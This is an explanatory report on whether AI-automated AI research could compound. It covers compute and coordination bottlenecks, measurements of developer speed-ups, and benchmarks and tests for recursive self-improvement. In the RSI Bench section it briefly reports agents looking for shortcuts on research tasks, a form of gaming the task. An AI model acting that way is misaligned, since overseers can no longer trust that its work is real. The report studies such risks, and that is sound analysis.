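The long-run outcome depends on how quickly coordination improves. If coordination keeps up with the workforce, the usual predictions of an explosion are unaffected. If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, the explosion comes later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. Trammell expects coordination to improve sharply when agents replace people, because agents can share code and experiment logs without years of training, but that would also be a one-time gain.

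Trammell doesn't claim that these limits will prevent an explosion. Each agent could become more capable, and developers could make agents more varied in how they think. At present, copies of a model share the same biases, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Hardly anyone has measured how fast coordination improves, so his argument mostly adds uncertainty to forecasts based on past growth.

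### Data and human judgement

Cunningham and colleagues include high-quality data among the inputs that could run short, but cite work by Anson Ho and others arguing that most algorithmic progress helps models get more out of the same data. If so, better algorithms would relieve the shortage. Data quality also matters. Gundlach and colleagues mention one dataset whose creators reported a tenfold gain in training efficiency, though most older datasets in the same comparison were within a factor of three of one another. AI companies publish very little about their spending on data, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to running short.

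Human judgement may be scarcer than compute. *Does AI speed up research?* argues that agents lack the taste to find groundbreaking ideas, and expresses doubt that they can automate research. The evidence in Cunningham and colleagues' survey is mixed. One study found that reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, while another found weaknesses in both taste and execution. In AI companies' own tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but usually failed at complex debugging.

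If ten people can each assess five results a day, agents that produce 500 results a day are no more useful than agents that produce 50, unless the agents can pick out the best ones. Better software alone could end this shortage of judgement, unlike a shortage of chips.

### What a company short of compute can do

A company can get more out of its compute by choosing its experiments better or running smaller ones. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a company that can predict full-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. But a fixed advantage like this does not change their condition for an explosion. To change it, AI would have to keep getting better at selecting experiments and extrapolating from them. Early progress includes the TasteVal tests of October 2026, in which Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts.

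Gundlach and colleagues' experiments support this reply too. They showed that the Transformer's advantage grows with size using only tiny models, by testing a range of sizes and measuring how the advantage changed. A company could screen new designs the same way. It would still need large runs to check whether the trend held, and unlike Gundlach and colleagues, it would not know in advance which design would win.

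The other option is to earn the money for more chips. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year.

Even a weak link from capability to revenue can matter. Suppose a software loop has an R_AI of 0.67, and a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes models 2% more capable, as does a 1% rise in training compute. Suppose also that models that are 1% more capable raise the budget for chips by 0.1%, and that 1% more research compute makes progress 0.5% faster. Cunningham and colleagues' formula then adds 0.2 for training compute and 0.17 for research compute, bringing the total to 1.03, just above the threshold. The formula assumes that computing power builds up in proportion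 to the budget, which would fail if chip factories could not keep up with demand.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that the world's computing capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year. One company can grow faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. If its capacity quadrupled every year, its share would rise by about half each year, so a company that started with 10% of the world's capacity would have more than a third after three years and would run out of chips to acquire in the sixth. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to get close to this limit within a few years. After that, their growth would depend much more directly on total chip production. Speeding up production would require dramatic economic changes, since the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

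Epoch AI also found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the same year. The supply of AI labour is therefore growing about 1.8 times as fast as general computing capacity, even before agents become more capable. If labour and compute are complements, each additional agent will help less than the one before.

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in models' capabilities, but he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if companies need compute mainly to discover better algorithms, and much less for the final training run. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

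Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models used no more than 10^26 operations, which weakens the idea that progress requires ever-larger training runs. backslashN reports a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning, so the later gains didn't depend on a large amount of uncounted training. But the disclosure doesn't cover how much compute Anthropic used for experiments, the input that matters most to the bottleneck argument. Tadepalli credits experiment compute with much of Anthropic's recent acceleration and thinks this favours regulations that restrict compute for research and development.

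Lorica reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check that judgement because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster. The finding also covers only one year, so it doesn't rule out a later shortage that begins when the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's chips.

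### An experiment on labour and compute

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare the teams' progress. Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's data, in which prices, staff and model sizes all changed together. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials of their own.

Such an experiment would be expensive with human researchers, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

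Doubling one input would reveal little about σ, however. With equal weights, twice the labour raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and few managers could estimate their progress precisely enough to tell these cases apart. Ten times the labour, which AI agents make affordable, would raise output to 1.8 times its original level if σ is 0.5 and to 4.3 times if it is 2.

Doubling both inputs is a better test of Trammell's argument. If twice the labour and twice the compute produce much less than twice the progress in the same time, the team is duplicating work or waiting for steps that have to happen in order. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as making a small language model faster to train, and finding the point at which more agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would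 show how far that point can move.

The gains that Gundlach and colleagues describe would not show up in a small language model. To test for them, a company would have to train full-size models using the best ideas from teams with little compute and the best from teams with plenty. If the ideas from the teams with little compute did equally well at full size, a shortage of chips would slow automated research much less.

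## Do faster tasks make a faster team?

Estimates of how much AI tools speed up researchers at the leading AI companies range from about 1.3 times to 12 times. Some of the spread is real uncertainty, but much of it comes from people measuring different things. A researcher who finishes a task in a fifth of the usual time has an uplift of 5 on that task. Her team's uplift depends on how much of her work speeds up this much, how valuable that work is, and how long it sits before someone checks it.

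### Three answers for one engineer

Suppose an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests, which take five. (A pull request is a bundle of proposed code changes that colleagues review before it joins the shared code.) An AI tool then cuts a pull request to one hour and does nothing for documents. METR (2026) uses this example to show that there are three reasonable ways to say how much faster she has become:

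- Her old day's work, four documents and most of one pull request, would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 1.7.
- She now finishes four documents and four pull requests a day, which would have taken 24 hours without AI, an uplift of 3.
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, its value has risen 2.2-fold.

Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the other two, provided that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. Someone who guesses how long today's work would have taken without AI is estimating the highest of the three.

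That guess can exceed the gain in value by any amount. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call work that people do only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks". One of the two researchers began building personal apps when Claude could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would once have taken months, but he had built almost none before, which suggests they were never worth much to him. A little of this work can greatly inflate the average speedup. If an academic spends a tenth of her week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, her week's work is 3.9 times as fast, even if nobody needed the website.

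METR (2026) estimated time savings from the records of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The estimates ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13 on the tasks where they used the agent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true productivity gain, which it believes is substantially lower.

### From code to finished software

Even valuable work can pile up while it waits for review. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a day and can review 12. If AI doubles the number written to 20, the team finishes 12 a day, a gain of 20%, and the backlog grows by 8 a day. If a quarter of the changes also need a second review, the team finishes only 9.6 a day, fewer than the 10 it finished before AI. *Queue & AI* (2026) analyses software teams this way, as queues of work competing for scarce human attention.

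Data from GitHub, the website where most open-source developers share code, fit this pattern. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who had moved from autocomplete to interactive agents and then to autonomous agents wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but put out only 1.3 times as many releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

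Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of the AI-assisted stages and the human effort that follows, which makes the two strong complements. Their data exclude software that companies write for internal use, which includes most of the code behind AI research. A release can also contain more than it used to.

A company can relieve the pressure on reviewers by changing how it reviews. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers and found that the company reached that target in the tenth month, with 2.09 times as many pull requests per active developer. The paper's main estimate of AI's own contribution is a 1.46-fold increase, based on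 comparing each developer with their earlier self and with colleagues in the same month. Two stricter methods gave 1.14 and 1.18, and the 1.18 estimate was statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

The number of reviewers grew by half while the number of pull requests tripled, so each reviewer had twice the load. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo changes more often than before, so the company may have lost little by relying less on human review. But He and colleagues did not measure what the extra code accomplished.

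Anthropic has also found that human review has become a bottleneck as its engineers produce more code. Claude now checks every proposed change, and the company estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

### METR's trials

The clearest evidence that people misjudge their own speed comes from a study of early-2025 AI tools, which are now long out of date. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because they defined the tasks beforehand, they could not appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting one task into several.

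The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The setting was also hard for AI, since the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew them. Before the trial, fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor, its main AI code editor. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same developers.

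METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that with AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without it.

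Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to five hours each and the other five to one hour each, so the whole list takes 30 hours instead of 100, an actual speed-up of 3.3. If she withholds the five tasks that AI helps with most, the trial measures 25 hours instead of 50, a speed-up of 2.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people. Some developers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long a single task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models materially speed up developers, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. Developers' refusal to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them, though the first trial showed that people can like a tool that slows them down.

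### Eight times as much code

Using company records avoids the problem of recruiting volunteers. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The same article elsewhere uses 2021 to 2025 as the baseline, but output per engineer was flat until 2025.) By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July 2026 that this increase implies a researcher uplift above 2. He divides research into coding and everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that a line of code is worth as much as before.

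The simplest version is the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which people still spend half their time coding however fast coding gets. If they produce eight times as much code, coding is therefore eight times as fast, and total research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

The two kinds of work might be harder or easier to exchange than this formula assumes. With an elasticity of substitution σ between them, and coding g times as fast, the researcher uplift U and the increase in code M are

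U = [0.5·g^(σ−1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Kwa knows M and solves for the rest. If σ is 2 and M is about 8, for example, then g is about 4.8 and U is about 2.9, because 0.5 × 4.8 + 0.5 is 2.9 and 4.8²/2.9 is about 8.

| σ between coding and other work | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
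| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects offset each other. If coding and other work are complements, researchers shift time away from coding, so they can only have produced eight times as much code if coding has become extremely fast. That frees a lot of time for other work. If the two are substitutes, researchers shift time into coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same increase in code. The effects cancel almost exactly partly by luck, since they cancel best when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4. Kwa rules out values of σ well below 0.5 because they would imply that Anthropic's researchers spend only a few per cent of their time coding, which he doubts.

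In Kwa's most cautious model, if AI makes routine code eight times as fast to write, it makes high-stakes code only twice as fast. The uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much coding time went on routine code before AI. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and it would be higher if AI also helped with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

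### Where the calculation could fail

Others at METR disagree with Kwa, who lists several weaknesses in his own analysis. One is that AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4, and the cautious model then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

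Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025. Anthropic's output per person was then 2.5 times the baseline, and it more than tripled over the next two quarters. He concedes that people who have no time to read their code may let it bloat further.

The extra code may also do things that hardly matter. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to draw diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo an entire statistical method for a single check. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an organisation that went from about four million lines of AI-generated code a year to a projected fifteen million a month, but could not tie the increase to any business value. If AI code at Anthropic is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it is nearly worthless, eight times as much code amounts to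 2.7 times as much useful code, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift is 1.6.

Kwa's formulas account for code that is worth less, but they assume that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. Some may instead write more code because it has become fun. Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 0.25 makes the assumption look doubtful, although they measured a different pair of activities. If that elasticity applied at Anthropic, Kwa's equations would require coding to be about 270 times as fast. Kwa concludes that the elasticity must be higher, but it is also possible that people are writing more code than research needs.

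The GitHub data include a figure close to Anthropic's. Developers who adopted interactive agents wrote 8.4 times as many lines of code, for which Kwa's simple formula gives an uplift of 2.9, but they put out only 1.2 times as many releases. Releases are a crude measure of value, and open-source developers are not AI researchers. But there is no comparable count of finished research for Anthropic, so any inference from its code output to its research output depends on the model.

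The share of time that researchers once spent coding matters more than σ. Kwa holds this share at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, but says he is quite unsure of it. The Cobb-Douglas uplift is 2 if the share is one third and 1.9 if it is 30%.

An uplift of 2.5 is plausible for mid-2026, and so is one somewhat below 2. Both are consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace of progress, because that pace also depends on computing power. Kwa's figure is far below the tenfold uplift Cotra inferred later in the year from the speed of overall progress.

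### What staff say about their own work

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. On three differently worded questions about value, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much.

METR found reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group, though they may have overcorrected. On two or more survey questions, seven respondents claimed that AI had multiplied the value of their work at least tenfold. METR could inspect public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample wasn't representative.

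Anthropic has published its staff's estimates of how much AI raises their productivity in system cards, the documents that describe how a company tested a new model. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, the estimated gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with an average of 152%, or a factor of about 2.5. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median answer was about four times as much output as without AI. The question asked about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded some of the tasks they took on only because they had AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research pointed out that a fourfold gain is a strong claim if taken literally, because it means the company would be just as happy to lose its AI tools if all its technical employees could instead do four hours of work in every hour.

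Anthropic asked 16 employees a related question: could Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, replace an entry-level researcher within three months? It relied heavily on their answers when it argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises this question most sharply. It objects that the lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero. Anthropic also told staff at the top of the survey that their answers would help it rule a risk level in or out, and a table heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thinks both may have nudged people towards answers that ruled the risk out.

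Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked them, but not the others, to clarify what they meant. One of the five never answered the question directly, and according to METR, Anthropic counted this as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the survey.

These flaws would tend to make the model look less capable, whereas people tend to overestimate their own speed, so one cannot discount all staff surveys by the same amount. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity within the company.

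### What repeated measurement would add

Even if better surveys established that Anthropic's researchers had an uplift of exactly 2.5, that figure would measure only the constant factor m in the Jones model. It would give no information about the exponent φ, so researchers couldn't use it to tell a one-time gain from a compounding one.

The existing time series are hard to interpret. METR's median respondent put the value of AI at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027, which is a rise of 54% and then 25%. Code output per person at Anthropic rose by 130% in the first quarter of 2026 and by 38% in the second. Growth appears to be slowing in both series, but METR's figures combine a recollection, an estimate and a forecast, while Anthropic's include an unfinished quarter and don't account for changes in what the code was for.

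He et al. have a longer record from one company, where the average gain was 1.32 three months after a developer adopted AI, 1.27 after six and 1.41 after nine. AI users did not clearly pull further ahead of their colleagues after any of three major model releases. This looks like a one-time gain, but only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, too few for a precise comparison.

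Fixed tasks remove one source of confusion, because people cannot switch to work that suits the newest tool. Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same test, which is to speed up the training code for a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These numbers depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so Anthropic advises readers to look at the comparison between models. The test also measures a model working alone on a task with a clear score, and a team may gain much less.

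A company could run the same kind of test on teams. It would randomly assign teams to work on a set of research problems with either older or newer tools, under a fixed budget of computing power and fixed standards for an acceptable result. The clock would stop only when reviewers accepted the work, so the measured time would include any backlog in review. Comparing this year's tools with last year's, instead of with no AI, might also avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial.

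Repeating the test with each generation would show how much research productivity rises for a given rise in model capability. This is the elasticity r in Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration. By their rough calibration, if productivity rose from 2 to 2.4 times its level without AI while the ECI rose 4.5 points, the loop would be far below the threshold. If productivity instead rose from 2 to 4 times that level, the loop would be at the threshold.

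Fixed tasks also have drawbacks. They measure the uplift on old work, which understates the gain when tools make new kinds of research worthwhile. The tasks can also leak into training data, and teams will be faster the second time they do them. The company would therefore need new tasks of similar difficulty, and would have to check that similarity by running old and new tasks side by side with the same tools.

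## Does each generation of tools speed up the next?

Timing teams on a fixed set of research problems shows how much improved tools help with research in general. A more direct test is to time a team as it uses its coding agent to build a better one, then uses that agent to build the next. The number of staff, the computing budget and the size of the required improvement stay the same for every build. If successive builds take less time, the improved tools are the most likely reason.

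### Timing each build

Suppose the first build takes 100 hours and the second takes 70. The times could continue in either of these ways:

| Build | Fading series (hours) | Logarithmic gain | Steady series (hours) | Logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 2 | 70 | 0.36 | 70 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 55 | 0.24 | 49 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 47 | 0.16 | 34.3 | 0.36 |

The logarithmic gain is the natural logarithm of the old time divided by the new one.

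In the fading series, each gain is about a third smaller than the one before, which makes the loop gain about 0.67. All the gains together, including those still to come, add up to about 1.07, so the build time levels off at a little under 35 hours. After that, the team keeps making equally large improvements about 2.9 times as fast as at the start, but its pace no longer increases.

In the steady series, the loop gain is 1 and every build takes 70% as long as the last. Even infinitely many builds would take only 100/(1 − 0.7), or about 333 hours, which is just under two weeks. In practice, some of the work would take a minimum time. Suppose 10 of the first 100 hours are spent on automated tests that no tool can shorten, and the other 90 shrink by 30% with each build. The builds then take 100, 73, 54 and 41 hours, and the percentage of time saved falls with each build even though the tools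 are still improving at the same rate. The team should therefore time the tests separately.

Two builds aren't enough to tell the series apart, and three may not be either. If each build time could be off by 10% in either direction, the ranges for the third build overlap (49.5 to 60.5 hours in one series, 44 to 54 in the other) and don't separate until the fourth.

The job may also get easier or harder between builds, so the test needs a control group that does each build with the original tool. If the fourth build takes 47 hours with the newest tool and 140 with the original, the tools have become three times as fast while the job has become 1.4 times as hard. Each build also needs new staff of similar skill, since people get faster with practice. The team has to keep the same language model inside the agent throughout, so that none of the gain comes from outside the loop.

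A company could run this test on an agent harness in a few weeks. For whole models, one generation takes months and an enormous amount of compute, and nobody can hold everything else constant for that long.

### Recursive gain

Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement amounts to a formal version of this test. A system shows "positive recursive gain" if its successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. The system must also have helped produce the successor. One can check this by altering part of the system and seeing whether the successor comes out differently.

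The definition measures each improvement against the system that produced it, because otherwise almost any better tool would meet it. An agent that solves 60% of a set of problems can easily help build another that solves 60%, but this is little evidence of how long it would take to reach 80%.

Both series in the table show positive recursive gain at every build, since each tool builds its successor faster than the previous tool did. Positive gain therefore shows that the loop works, but determining whether it compounds requires comparing the sizes of successive gains.

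Sunehag also counts human and machine work separately, because they can move in opposite directions. Suppose one build takes 100 hours of staff time and 1,000 hours of chip time, and the next takes 50 hours of staff time and 3,000 hours of chip time. If 10 staff hours and 500 chip hours are available each day, and both kinds of work can happen at once, the build time falls from ten days to six. The loop looks stronger to a company short of staff. But chip time now limits how fast a build can finish, and tripling it again would lengthen the next build to 18 days. The timing test therefore needs a fixed computing budget.

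### Tools that have improved themselves

Since at least 2025, Google has used its Gemini models to help speed up Gemini's own training. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic checks score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. One of the programs it improved was a kernel used to train Gemini. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the kernel became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

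The gain did feed back into training, but its effect was very small. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that saves 1% of total training time, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than about 5%. A 1% saving would shorten a 100-day training run for the next Gemini by one day.

AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. If Google's capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, as worldwide capacity does, it grows by that much in less than three days. The larger effect may be on staff time, since Google DeepMind reports that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. How much this helped the next model depends on what the experts did with the time they saved.

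A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the agent had become a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. One of its circuit designs went into the chips, and in two days it found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory), work that had previously taken people months. The update has no new figure for Gemini's training time to compare with the first 1%. It also reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's code had probably been tuned much less than Gemini's, which would fit the idea that such an agent makes large gains on its first pass and small ones later.

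Self-modifying agents come closer to the timing test. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues had a simple coding agent repeatedly rewrite its own harness while the language model stayed the same. They saved each working version as a possible starting point for later rounds. The agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, and from 14% to 31% on a test covering several programming languages.

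Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a control in which the original agent wrote all the modifications. Gains tapered off sooner in the control, which suggests that the improved agents had become better at improving agents. This is direct evidence of feedback. But the researchers measured test scores instead of the work needed for each equal step of improvement, so their results can't distinguish a loop gain of 0.3 from one of 0.9. Changes to the harness can also improve an unchanged model's performance only up to a point.

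The later *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) favours agents whose descendants do well, based on the finding that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents rewrite the procedure that generates the modifications. The agents added features such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance, which also helped in other kinds of task. This is closer to Sunehag's definition than a higher coding score is, because the agents get better at making improvements.

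The big software rewrites of 2026 show how much work a tool can do in one round. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. Claude rewrote its roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with a team's support and about $120,000 of AI use. He estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two.

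Both projects could speed up later ones. Anthropic owns Bun and runs its coding agent, Claude Code, on it, and GitHub's rewrite produced a new harness for a coding agent. But a rewrite mostly reproduces what a program already does, and a coding agent spends much of its time waiting for the language model, which a new harness doesn't speed up. Neither account includes timings for a later project done with the rebuilt software. To test whether the Copilot rewrite speeds up later work, GitHub could give another large rewrite to two similar groups of engineers with the same AI budget, one using the old harness and the other the new one. Until someone does this, the rewrites are evidence only of high uplift on work with a clear specification.

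### What research benchmarks can measure

Two benchmarks from late 2026 test the skills that a self-improving system would need. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) presents 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, such as choosing training data, designing models and making trained models run faster. For each task, an agent gets a working solution and up to 12 hours on a high-end chip to improve it. Its score is how much of the gap it closes between that solution and the best result theoretically possible. If the starting solution gets 11% of problems right and the agent raises that to 74%, it has closed 71% of the gap to 100%.

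The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average. On tasks in pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet". They found that agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts.

The 6.2% may understate what the agents achieved. For some tasks, the score measures progress toward a loss of zero, which no model can reach because it would have to predict every word of a text perfectly. If the starting solution has a loss of 3.0 and the lowest achievable loss is 2.5, an agent that reached 2.5 would score only 17%. The announcement also has no scores for human researchers, so it is unclear whether an expert with the same 12 hours would close 10% of the gap or 60%.

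RSI Bench is stronger evidence against full automation of AI research than against compounding, which doesn't depend on full automation. No particular score marks the point where compounding starts. Every model also starts from the same solution and makes one round of improvements, which aren't passed on to the next model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about five points more than GPT-6 Astra, which came out roughly a month earlier, but the benchmark can't show whether GPT-6 Astra helped build the newer model. A chained version could test for compounding better by giving each model the training code, data filters and checking tools that its predecessor had improved, and requiring it to improve them further.

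*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures something closer to speed. It tests one part of "research taste", the ability to design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and the same separate coding agent carries it out in every run, so a model can't score well just by writing better code. Each run gets 40 hours on one chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each of the eight tasks, and the best human attempt on each task became the standard for comparison.

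Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed roughly 17 hours to get a result that took the expert 40. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

This acceleration doesn't appear in the quality of the final results. Models' performance after the full 40 hours has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no statistically significant break. Both trends can be right because most projects make quick progress at first and slow progress later, so a slightly better researcher can match a rival's final result in much less time. If the second 20 hours of a run normally improve the result by only 5%, a model that does 5% better from the start reaches the same result in half the time. The three-month doubling is therefore good evidence that models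 waste fewer experiments, but much weaker evidence that they can find improvements their predecessors would have missed.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found that none contained an invented component, meaning one absent from the existing literature. They also found none in about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined several and 8% modified one. The short tasks may give little reward for invention, so the result doesn't show that models lack an ability that experts used.

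Real research also rarely comes with a reliable score to aim at. When the researchers hid the scoring method from two models on four tasks, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half. The drop was similar for the older and the newer model, so there was no sign that the trend would be slower under these conditions, but four tasks are too few to be sure.

Like the timing test, TasteVal fixes the staff, the computing budget and the task, but the models aren't building their successors. Chips, staff and training data all grew while these models were being developed, and any of them could have caused the faster trend. TasteVal adds an estimate of how much a more capable model improves the productivity of experiments, which is one link in the loop.

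### How much each capability point must add

By the rough calibration of Cunningham and colleagues, each ECI point must make research about 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. The 15% comes from requiring the product of three numbers to be greater than 1:

(return to research) × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per rise in efficiency) > 1

The return to research is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have grown equally fast. Multiplying efficiency by e, or about 2.7, adds about 6.5 points to the ECI. For each generation of tools to speed up the next, the natural log of research effort must therefore rise by more than 1/6.5, or 0.154, per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

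A fourfold rise over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 comes to only about 9% per point. To reach the threshold over that span, effort would have had to rise by a factor of e^(16/6.5), which is 11.7. (Compounding the rounded 15% over 16 points gives only 9.4.)

Anthropic's staff later reported a nearly twelvefold speedup in the informal Slack polls that Cotra cites. This matches the threshold figure but does not mean that the loop has crossed the threshold, because the staff were describing how much faster they worked, while the threshold concerns total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments have equal weight, a twelvefold speedup raises effort only about 3.5-fold, or 8% per point, and it would take a speedup of about 137-fold to raise effort 11.7-fold. The staff were also using newer internal models, which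 probably score higher than Opus 4.8. If those models were 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, effort would have to rise almost 22-fold to cross the threshold. People also tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table uses the range of estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite and holds growth in research effort at threefold a year.

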